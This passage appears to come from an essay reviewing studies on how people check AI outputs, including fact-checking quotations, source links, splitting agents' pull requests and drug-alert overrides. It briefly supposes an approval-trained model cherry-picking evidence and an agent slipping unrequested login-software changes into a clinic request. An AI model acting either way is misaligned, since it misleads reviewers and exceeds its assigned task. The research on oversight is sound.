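Later work shows that checking doesn't always help with hard tasks. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) had 200 people guess professions from short biographies and an AI's suggestion. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. The highlights reduced overreliance on the AI for easy biographies, but this benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder, which looks like the reverse of the maze result. But the tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes effort but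 has one clear solution, so a highlighted path exposes a wrong answer. A hard biography is short but fits several professions, and highlighting the word "patients" doesn't help a reader decide whether its subject is a physician or a surgeon.

Doctors face both kinds of difficulty. Finding one abnormal result in a 200-page chart is like the large maze, and quoting the result with a link to its place in the chart could save most of the work. An ambiguous shadow on a scan is more like the hard biography. Predictions are even harder to check, because a reviewer has nothing to compare them with when the decision is due. Fok and Weld give the example of predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

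### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* tested checkable evidence on a more realistic task. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Trained raters determined whether each one was accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects verbatim quotations, reasons from them and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that reached the same verdict.

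The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Paid online raters working without it were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority did better than the AI, with 71.3% right compared with 60.5%. When people decided those 280 sentences and the AI decided the rest, accuracy on the full set rose to 89.3%.

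The researchers next tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences it found hardest. They compared ten conditions, with about 72 raters in each. One group had no help. The other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's work: the search results alone, those results with selected quotations, various combinations of quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, or two arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". The table gives results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences.

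| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. For d′, any rating that differs from the AI's verdict counts as a rejection, even if the rater never saw the verdict. Quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but made raters much more likely to repeat its mistakes. The verdict thus mostly made raters less suspicious, while the quotations made them better at telling the AI's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones.

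Raters also did significantly worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw a verdict with a confidence figure and no evidence. A verdict alone had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference, perhaps because raters still had to find the relevant passage. The opposed arguments neither helped nor hurt, but this was a weak test of debate between models because the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides and raters had to read about twice as much text as in any other group.

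The advantage of quotations is less certain than it may appear from the table. Overall, raters with quotations did significantly better than those with no help, with opposed arguments, or with only a verdict and confidence, but not significantly better than those who saw the reasoning along with the verdict. Every form of help also made raters slower. If quotations made each check quicker, raters seem to have used the extra time to check more, which is good for accuracy but won't reduce a hospital's workload.

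Higher pay helped little in this study, unlike in the maze experiments. Some raters were offered a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw reasoning and verdicts still followed the AI's mistakes, and overall accuracy did not rise significantly in any group. Among raters who worked without help, the bonus did raise accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters offered the bonus also gained less from quotations, and their remaining gain of 3.5 percentage points could have been due to chance.

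The researchers collected more ratings from people who had quotations, to see how much they could improve the combined system. These raters' majority view was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences. Replacing the unaided ratings with theirs raised the combined system's accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 89.3% to 91.3%. The AI alone was right on 87.7%, which means it got about 236 sentences wrong, compared with about 167 for the combined system with the new ratings.

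Some of that last gain probably came from practice. The 89.3% came from the first round, whereas many of the raters who saw quotations could have taken part in earlier experiments. In a later wave, with a more experienced pool of raters, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3%. The combined system reached 90.3% when raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw quotations, a negligible difference. Showing individual raters a verdict with its reasoning and confidence now made them significantly less accurate on the hard sentences, at 70.0%. The decline was not significant when the confidence figure was left out.

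Quotations may have stopped helping because raters became better at searching, so doing the work themselves took less effort and the quotations saved them less of it. If so, linked evidence in a hospital might help new staff but do little for experienced ones. The hospital would need to repeat its tests as its staff and the model improve.

### Whether people open the sources

The quotations in the DeepMind study were already on the screen, whereas many AI products provide only a link that the reader has to decide to open. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle false AI answers. They found that sources and noticeable contradictions reduce reliance on wrong answers more dependably than general warnings that the AI can make mistakes. But only six of the 18 studies they list examined whether people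 checked anything. The others mostly recorded the final decision, which doesn't show whether someone found the error or just felt doubtful.

Two experiments recorded what people opened. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents that opened in the same window. They chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 1.

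These participants checked far more than most users do, partly because the documents were one click away and the task was explicitly about fact-checking. Asking for more research was also an unusually easy way to reject a verdict, since participants didn't have to do the research themselves. All the groups had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped.

It does show that explanations can discourage checking. Among people who saw only the verdict and its certainty, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who also read an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who also read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. The explanations referred to specific passages, so some readers may reasonably have felt they had seen enough. People who read explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

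In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with ordinary links. They asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI answered half of the questions correctly. Each AI answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both an explanation and links. In the next table, a rejection is a final answer that differs from the AI's.

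| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, which happened because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people less suspicious of all answers, right or wrong. Sources alone led them to reject more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, as a checkable output should. However, they still failed to reject more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

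Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have clicked more. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, yet when the AI was wrong, nearly two thirds of answers from people who had opened one were still wrong. With a link to a web page, unlike a quotation, the reader still has to find the relevant line and work out what it implies.

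Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers could be checked with even less effort because they contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. This difference is based on only three questions, which the researchers hadn't designed to test the effect of contradictions. But the effort of checking is unlikely to explain the 69.7%, since the refutation was on the screen and took at most one division. People probably weren't looking for a contradiction, and highlighting the two figures might have helped more than adding another source.

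### Citations as reassurance

Sceptics object that readers take a citation as proof that someone has already checked the claim. Some participants in Kim's experiment found answers more credible just because they had sources. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised people's average confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most of those answers were still wrong. Physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda's group were also much more likely to give up a correct diagnosis when a source seemed to support the system's wrong one.

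Lawyers are a more extreme example. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers who filed documents with citations that an AI had invented. Few claims are easier to check than whether a court case exists, and lawyers have both the training and a strong professional reason to do it, so making a claim easy to check evidently doesn't ensure that anyone will check it.

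The objection is strongest against bare links. Software can confirm that a cited document exists and that a quotation appears in it word for word, as DeepMind's fact-checker did before anyone saw its evidence. This saves reviewers from spending time on invented sources. Reviewers still have to judge whether the quoted passage supports the claim, which is quicker if the two are side by side. Leaving out the verdict, where the task allows it, also gives people a reason to read the passage. This isn't possible when AI drafts replies for a doctor's inbox, because a drafted reply is itself a recommendation.

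### Selective evidence

A quotation can be accurate and still mislead if the system leaves out opposing evidence. A draft might quote three normal blood pressure readings and omit two high ones from the same month. *Show me the evidence* warns that such cherry-picking could be very persuasive, especially when the documents are long. Its participants didn't know where the documents came from, and some took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

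The DeepMind results are mildly reassuring. Even when the fact-checker reached the wrong verdict, raters who read the quotations from that run did no worse than raters without help. Perhaps the quotations were often sound and the model drew the wrong conclusion from them. The researchers had also trained the fact-checker to look for contradicting evidence, and raters could see the rest of its search results. A model trained to win approval might select its evidence quite differently.

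Fok and Weld's mazes suggest a fairer way to select evidence. Suppose an AI has to identify the nearest of three exits and draws a path to the one it recommends. The path proves that the exit is reachable but not that the other two are further away, so the reviewer still has most of the work to do. If the AI draws the shortest path to each exit, the reviewer can compare them. Similarly, a claim that blood pressure is under control should come with every reading from a stated period, and a choice between two diagnoses should come with the evidence for both. The extra evidence takes longer to read, but a reviewer can notice a missing date much more easily than a missing argument.

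### Omissions

Checking what an output contains doesn't reveal what it lacks. In the draft from Biro's experiment that missed a child's ketoacidosis, every sentence about stomach viruses could have had an accurate source beside it. A doctor who checked them all would have found nothing wrong and might have sent the draft with more confidence. Fok and Weld describe a similar asymmetry in mazes, where a valid path proves that a way out exists but an invalid one doesn't prove that there is none. The doctor may have to read the whole chart to confirm that the draft overlooked nothing, which is the work it was supposed to save.

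Designers can make some omissions checkable by having the system answer a fixed list of questions. For a vomiting child, the questions might cover unusual thirst, frequent urination and drowsiness. The system would answer each one with a quote from the parent's message or "not mentioned". The doctor would then see the thirst and know what else to ask the parent. This works only for dangers that somebody thought to list, and a completed list may make a draft look more thorough than it is, as the five-item lists of diagnoses seem to have done for radiologists. The system could also show the parent's message beside the draft and mark every sentence of the message that the draft doesn't address. This would help the doctor catch a neglected symptom that wasn't on the list, provided the parent had mentioned it.

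## The case for small, separable pieces of work: evidence from code review

A reviewer may have to check hundreds of claims before deciding whether to accept an output, even if each claim is easy to check. Rejecting the whole output also means losing whatever was good in it. Advocates of splitting outputs into small pieces say this solves both problems, and the doctor who kept a draft's sentence about the knee and deleted the rest faced neither. Code review is the best place to test the argument, because researchers have records of hundreds of thousands of real reviews and have run experiments with planted errors.

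### How code review works

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of edits into the main copy. It includes a description and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, grouped by file. Automated tests check whether the new version still behaves as expected. Another programmer reads the edits, comments on particular lines, and then approves the request, closes it, or asks for changes, in which case the author revises the code and the reviewer looks again. AI agents now write and submit whole pull requests.

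In *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, Davila and Nunes (2021) found that most of the problems people fix during review concern how easy the code will be to maintain, rather than bugs, and that open-source review requests receive only two or three comments on average.

### One change of 900 lines, or six of 150

Suppose a clinic asks an AI agent to add text-message reminders to its booking system, and the agent writes 900 lines of code. It could submit them as one pull request or as these six:

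| Piece (150 lines each) | What the reviewer might object to | What happens if they refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Store phone numbers and consent | Consent is "yes" unless the patient says otherwise | Pieces 4 and 5 have to wait |
| 2. Tidy up the appointment code | It changes how cancellations work | The old code stays |
| 3. Write the messages | They mention the patient's illness | Someone rewrites the messages |
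| 4. Send the messages on time | It ignores daylight saving time | Reminders start later |
| 5. Let patients opt out | The link works only once | Reminders start later |
| 6. Replace the login software | Nobody asked for this | Nothing |

The reviewer can close the sixth request in one sentence, and anyone can confirm the reason by reading the clinic's instructions. In the 900-line version, the reviewer first has to notice the new login software among the other changes. They can then ask the agent to remove it instead of closing the whole request, which would discard all six pieces. But none of the code takes effect until the reviewer has settled every objection, and they may have to defend delaying five useful pieces over one bad one.

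An invented example shows where small pieces save time. Every 150 lines take 15 minutes to read and have a 10% chance of containing a serious error. Reading finds half of these errors, and each missed error takes 350 minutes to repair. After a rejection, the reviewer must read the whole replacement. Reading one 150-line piece therefore saves 10% × 50% × (350 − 15) = 16.75 minutes on average, slightly more than the 15 minutes it takes.

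Reading all 900 lines as one request takes 90 minutes and prevents 105 minutes of repairs on average. But there is a 26% chance that the reviewer finds at least one error and has to read all 900 lines again, which adds 24 minutes on average. That reduces the saving to 81 minutes, which is less than the 90 minutes the first reading takes, so reviewing the request isn't worth the time, although the code and the errors are the same.

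Small requests save time only because the reviewer has less to reread after a correction. If the agent corrects only the faulty lines and the software shows the reviewer just those corrections, rejecting the large request takes almost as little of the reviewer's time as rejecting a small one. And if the reviewer needs two extra minutes to open each small request and work out what it is for, the small requests aren't worth reading either. The case for small requests would be much stronger if reviewers also found more of the errors in them.

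### Size and order

Small changes may be easier to review well. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which reviewers did significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones.

Reviewers' attention also seems to run out partway through a change. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects and found that files near the top received more comments, even after adjusting for the number of lines added and other differences. The researchers then asked 106 developers to review a change of five short files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. They swapped those two files for half the developers.

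One bug was in the code for a shop's discounts. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received 10% off, but the code left out level 2. Developers had 64% lower odds of finding this bug when its file came last. If half of them would find it in the first file, only about 26% would find it in the last. The other bug was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program run on into code meant for a different case. Its position made no difference, perhaps because programmers recognise this mistake on sight, whereas the discount bug shows up only when someone compares the code with its documentation. The five files totalled only about 250 lines, so attention can fade well before line 900.

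Records of real projects are less favourable to small changes. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files. Each additional file reduced a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7%, so the odds in a ten-file request are roughly half those in a two-file request. This could be because reviewers skim large requests, or because large requests contain more routine edits that need no comment.

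But files in the smallest requests needed bug fixes about as often as files in the largest. In requests of two or three files, more than 60% of the files needed a bug fix the next time anyone changed them, compared with 35% in requests of ten files and more than 59% in requests of more than twenty. The researchers suggest that very small requests may give reviewers too little context.

That explanation may be right, but the measure of bugs is loose. A file counted as buggy if the next pull request to change it included a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "error". By this measure 57% of files had bugs, though that figure probably includes a lot of ordinary maintenance. Pull request size also explained very little of the variation. The study is a reasonable warning against assuming that smaller pull requests are always safer, but it doesn't support ten files as a target.

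### Splitting one change in two

Di Biase's group directly tested splitting code changes. They gave 28 professional developers and students about 100 lines of new code for a simple arcade game, with three planted bugs. The code made two unrelated changes, one to an enemy's behaviour and one to how the program was organised. Half the reviewers received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in two separate pull requests.

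| | One request | Two requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found (out of 42 chances) | 20 | 17 |
| Reports of bugs that didn't exist | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

In this experiment, splitting the change did not help reviewers find more bugs, but it made their objections more credible by reducing false alarms. Reviewers of the single request were right in 77% of their bug reports (20 of 26), compared with 94% (17 of 18) for reviewers of the split version. One false alarm came from a reviewer who thought only one part of the program used a certain method, when related parts used it too.

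The evidence for even this benefit is thin. Di Biase and colleagues report the difference in false alarms as significant (p = 0.03), but it rests on seven mistakes, six in one group and one in the other, each by a different person. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives p = 0.08. An earlier experiment by Tao and Kim had more encouraging results. Its 18 students did better on review tasks when changes were split, and took about as long.

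Neither result provides much evidence about a 900-line change. Even the unsplit request was only 100 lines, about as small as advocates of small changes would want, and every reviewer had the same amount of code to read in one sitting.

### Starting from someone else's comments

Reviewers rarely see a change without earlier reviewers' comments beside it. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) ran a test with 85 developers and found that a comment about one kind of bug did not make reviewers worse at finding other kinds. When the comment was about a bug that people usually forget to look for, it reminded reviewers to look for more of the same kind.

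A complete review written by an AI seems to have a different effect. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to faulty logic, in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. They analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. Developers worked alone in the first condition and started from a review by GPT-4 in the second. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as the work of an AI.

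An AI review of this kind already comes in small, separable pieces, since the developer can keep, edit or delete each comment. Developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 reported. GPT-4 found 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers' final reviews contained a median of 50%, the same as the reviews of developers who worked alone. If they had also found half of the problems GPT-4 missed, they would have reached about 71%. The remaining problems may have been harder to find, but the developers also seem to have stopped looking for them. Their comments stayed close to the lines GPT-4 flagged and covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers who worked alone.

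The reviews that started from GPT-4's were longer and reported more problems, 11.8 on average compared with 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Developers took an average of 42 minutes alone, 56 minutes with GPT-4's review and 57 minutes with the complete review, though these differences were not statistically significant. Even a complete review takes time to read and verify, but developers who had it usually reported every planted problem.

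GPT-4 is now far behind current models, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to how people would do with a review from a 2026 model, especially one trained specifically to find bugs. People may well still stay near flagged lines, because a better review gives them even less reason to look elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues rightly ask for replications. With 24 reviews per condition, their estimate is compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted problem.

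The contrast with Spadini's experiment suggests that the number of comments matters. One comment reminds reviewers of something to look for, while a full list looks like a complete review. Separate comments are easy to reject, but they don't help reviewers notice what the AI left out. Tufano's group recommends showing the AI's review only after the developer has finished their own.

### Code labelled as AI-written

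Agents could also mark which parts of a change an AI wrote, so that reviewers know where to look more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the original code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each of these passages carried the label for only some participants.

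People looked at code for longer when it had the label. The label added about 5 seconds to a typical 15 for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. Khojah and colleagues treat short eye movements as a sign of careful, line-by-line reading. Because the length of the eye movements did not change, they conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

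That conclusion rests on a rough measure, because someone who reads a line twice and thinks about it may move their eyes just as far each time. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to measure who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

The prompt may be more useful to reviewers than the label. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and seven of them treated it at least partly as a requirement and compared the code with it. A prompt gives the reviewer a standard that the code can fail to meet. "The clinic asked for reminders, and this replaces the login software" is a much better reason for rejection than "this looks like AI code". Prompts help most when each piece of work has its own prompt or a description of what it is supposed to do.

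### How people review agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and the remaining 16% had some visible human participation.

This looks like neglect, but people's own pull requests do no better in the same projects:

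| Pull requests in the same projects | By AI agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With visible human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed only by people, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that give an AI agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |

The main difference is that about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests tell an AI agent to do something, such as fix a failed check. Some of these instructions are partial rejections, which take very little effort because the reviewer doesn't have to write the correction or worry about a colleague's feelings. But reviewers don't always explain what was wrong, and they still have to check the new version.

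Duma and colleagues warn that a person can read and approve a request without leaving a comment, so the records understate human review. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Coding agents differ in how often people accept their work. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared an equal number of pull requests from each of five agents. OpenAI's Codex made relatively small changes and described them with headings and lists. People merged 83% of its requests, and the median time until a request was merged or closed was about a minute. GitHub Copilot made large changes with long descriptions. People merged 43% of its requests, and the median time was 13 hours.

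These figures don't establish that people can judge small, well-described changes quickly, because nobody can review much code in a minute. Perhaps many of these requests came from people who had already inspected the code elsewhere and only had to click "merge", or perhaps nobody inspected it. The agents also worked on different tasks in different projects, and Watanabe and colleagues are clear that their figures can't show that structure or size caused the difference. A high merge rate is also no evidence of good review, for the same reason that a hospital's approval rate isn't.

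### Reviewability debt

Reviewers often blame the size of a change for making it hard to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They introduce the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when a change looks complete but its purpose, limits, testing or ownership is unclear. An agent can write 900 lines in minutes, and the reviewer then has to work out why each part is there and whether anyone has tested it.

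Many respondents avoid this effort by putting the request off. Just over half (51%) said they were more likely to defer or skip an AI-written request if it was very large and not broken into parts, and the same share said this about requests that changed the program's behaviour without tests. More respondents (65%) said it about requests with vague or generic descriptions. One respondent had stopped reviewing broad AI-written reorganisations in one pass and now asks for "smaller staged PRs because the review cost grows very quickly".

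A reviewer can reject a change with little effort by asking for it to be split, because this doesn't require finding an error. Others can easily verify that a change is 900 lines long and has no tests. But those facts give them little reason to believe that the code is wrong, and an agent can respond by splitting the same code into six smaller changes.

Passing the automated tests doesn't remove the need to explain a change. The survey asked how willing people would be to accept various changes that had passed, without further explanation. For a reorganisation that was supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, 52% were likely to accept a person's version and 20% an AI's. The AI question always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than this gap. The requests were also hypothetical, and people may be less strict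 with real ones.

When the researchers asked for one rule that would help, only 14% of the 171 usable answers were to keep AI-written changes small or narrow. Limits on when people may use AI (37%) and requirements for evidence suited to the type of change (33%), such as a plan for undoing a database change, were more common. Reviewers evidently want smaller changes, but they don't think size is the only problem.

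### Errors between the pieces

Splitting the clinic's change could hide an error that would be visible in the whole. Suppose the first piece records a "1" for patients who have agreed to receive messages, and the fourth treats "1" as an opt-out. Each piece works as described and passes its own tests, but together they send reminders to exactly the patients who refused them.

A reviewer can find such an error only by comparing code in different places. According to Fregnan and colleagues, Baum's group found that reviewers with better working memory were better at finding these bugs, while memory mattered much less for other bugs. A 900-line request also strains memory, but it contains both pieces of code. With six requests, a reviewer may see the two pieces a week apart, or two reviewers may see one each.

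Advocates reasonably answer that the work should be divided by purpose instead of length. Cutting the code every 150 lines would separate things that belong together, but the login software has nothing to do with reminders, so submitting it separately does no harm. Where pieces depend on each other, the agent can submit them in order of dependency and state what each assumes about the others, so that "1 means the patient agreed" appears in both descriptions. Developers seem to want something similar within a single request. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman, Codabux and Roy, only 10% thought alphabetical order was the best way to list files, and 66% wanted tools to group related files or let them choose the order.

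The clinic should also test the finished feature before switching it on. A test in which one patient agrees to messages and another refuses would expose the error in seconds. Such tests catch only the conflicts somebody thinks to look for, so one person should still check how the pieces connect after approving each one.

### Many small approvals

The other objection is that people who approve small things all day stop reading them, as may happen when an agent asks permission for every action. Splitting makes this more likely because it spreads the same number of errors over more requests, so each request is less likely to contain one. If each of the clinic's six pieces has a 10% chance of containing an error, the 900-line version has a 47% chance. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it would then be right 90% of the time with small requests, but only 53% of the time with large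 ones.

More requests also mean more interruptions. In the 2026 survey, 78% of respondents said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common. Some proposed limiting how many a contributor can have open at once. A rule that every change must be under 150 lines would make it harder for contributors to stay within such a limit.

This objection is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. Di Biase's reviewers saw at most two requests in a session of about a quarter of an hour, which is too short for approving to become a habit. A proper test would divide the same 900 lines into pieces, plant errors within and between them, and give the lines to some reviewers as one request and to others as six. It would mix these requests with dozens of sound ones over a normal week. It should also count the correct pieces that reviewers refused, since small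 pieces are so easy to refuse that people may start doing so without a good reason.

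## The case for changing the effort of accepting and overriding

Rejecting an output may take a reviewer more work than accepting it, even after they have spotted an error. Advocates of changing the effort each choice takes think it matters more than anything written on the screen. They argue that busy people take the easier path, so designers who want reviewers to stop wrong outputs should remove steps from rejecting or add steps to accepting.

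The quantities in the decision rule show how strong this argument can be. Suppose a doctor has read an AI draft and thinks the chance that it contains a serious error is p. Sending it risks a loss of p × L, while rejecting it takes k minutes longer than sending it. Rejecting is the better choice when

p > k ÷ L

With the earlier figures of 120 minutes for L and 20 for k, the doctor should reject a draft only if it is more than 17% likely to be wrong. But a doctor who feels only a tenth of the loss compares 20 minutes of rewriting with a loss of 12 minutes, so rejecting isn't worth it to them even when they know the draft is wrong. A confidence rating or a linked source wouldn't change that, because the doctor has already found the error. If k were cut to two minutes, the same doctor would reject any draft more than 17% likely to be wrong.

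Changing k in the formula makes reviewers more or less suspicious, but it helps them tell good outputs from bad ones only if the added step also makes them look at the evidence.

### Alerts and drafts put the work on opposite sides

The work of overriding a machine can depend on whose choice is already on the screen. When a doctor orders a drug and the software warns against it, the doctor can often override the warning with one click, while obeying it means cancelling the order and finding another drug. When software drafts a reply or a coding agent proposes a command, the reviewer can accept it with one click, but refusing it means working out what to do instead.

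So k is often negative for an alert and usually positive for a draft. If doctors just took the easier path, they would override most alerts and accept most drafts, and researchers could accuse the same doctors of both ignoring computers and trusting them too much. Inbox drafts are a partial exception. Stanford clinicians left about four in five unused, perhaps partly because a short reply takes little time to type.

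Designers have several ways to change the effort, and each works differently in the two situations:

| Device | On a drug alert | On an AI draft or action |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | A line beside the order, which the doctor can ignore | A label saying that AI wrote the draft |
| Soft stop | A window that the doctor closes with one click | A window that asks "Send this draft?" |
| Hard stop | The order doesn't go through until the doctor changes it or phones the pharmacy | The draft doesn't go out until the doctor has opened the chart |
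| Default | A safer drug is already ticked | The draft is already in the reply box |
| Required reason | The doctor must write why the patient needs the drug | The doctor must write why the draft is right, or why it is wrong |

Reviews of drug alerts usually call both kinds of stop "interruptive", because the doctor has to respond before carrying on. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), 58 of 69 studies reported that alerts improved prescribing, including all four studies of purely passive alerts. But most of the studies did not meet the review's quality criteria, and the weaker, non-randomised studies reported improvement more often (50 of 56) than the randomised trials did (8 of 13).

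One experiment supports requiring people to respond to alerts. Scott and colleagues found that prescribers were 3.6 times more likely to make an error when alerts required no action than when alerts required action, as cited by Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*.

### How little an override reveals

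Doctors override most drug alerts. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, across 23 studies.

Overriding an alert takes about as little effort as a rejection can, but when doctors override most alerts, a hospital learns very little from each override. If doctors override a share r of all alerts, an overridden alert can be at most 1 ÷ r times as likely to be wrong as the average alert, even if doctors override every wrong one. At an override rate of 90%, that is 1.11 times, so if 20% of all alerts are wrong, at most 22% of the overridden ones are.

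To find out whether overrides were justified, researchers have had pharmacists and doctors go back through the records. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. One of the studies in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered several types of alert at once:

| Type of alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
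|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, so the override rates did not show that they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. The hospital should have made the allergy alerts more accurate.

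The judgements of which overrides were appropriate are themselves shaky. Experts within a study generally agreed with each other, but each study used its own criteria, and the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% in one study to 95% in another. Doctors' most common reasons for overriding were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A colleague can check the chart for past tolerance straight away, but can check the monitoring only later, by seeing whether the doctor ordered the blood test.

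Timing also affects the effort. In the London hospital that Bell and colleagues observed, one alert prompted prescribers to assess the patient's risk of blood clots before ordering any medicine. On ward rounds, junior doctors had to keep up with their seniors and overrode it 14 times out of 15. At other times they overrode it 6 times out of 19. The wording was the same, so it can't explain the difference. The study's abstract reports that prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts, but its detailed results list 119 alerts, of which they overrode 77, or 65%.

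### A hard stop that delayed treatment

If overriding is too easy, designers can make it harder. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial of this approach that they and their colleagues began in 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals. Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, as usual. In the other group, a window blocked the order. The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

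The block worked in the sense that clinicians often complied with it. After 57% of the 194 alerts, they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the alert would have appeared.

The hospital's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was right to deny the control group such an obviously useful alert. It later stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed or prevented treatment for four patients who needed the blocked drug. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never got the preventive dose. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but these were four of only 52 patients whose orders had set off the alert.

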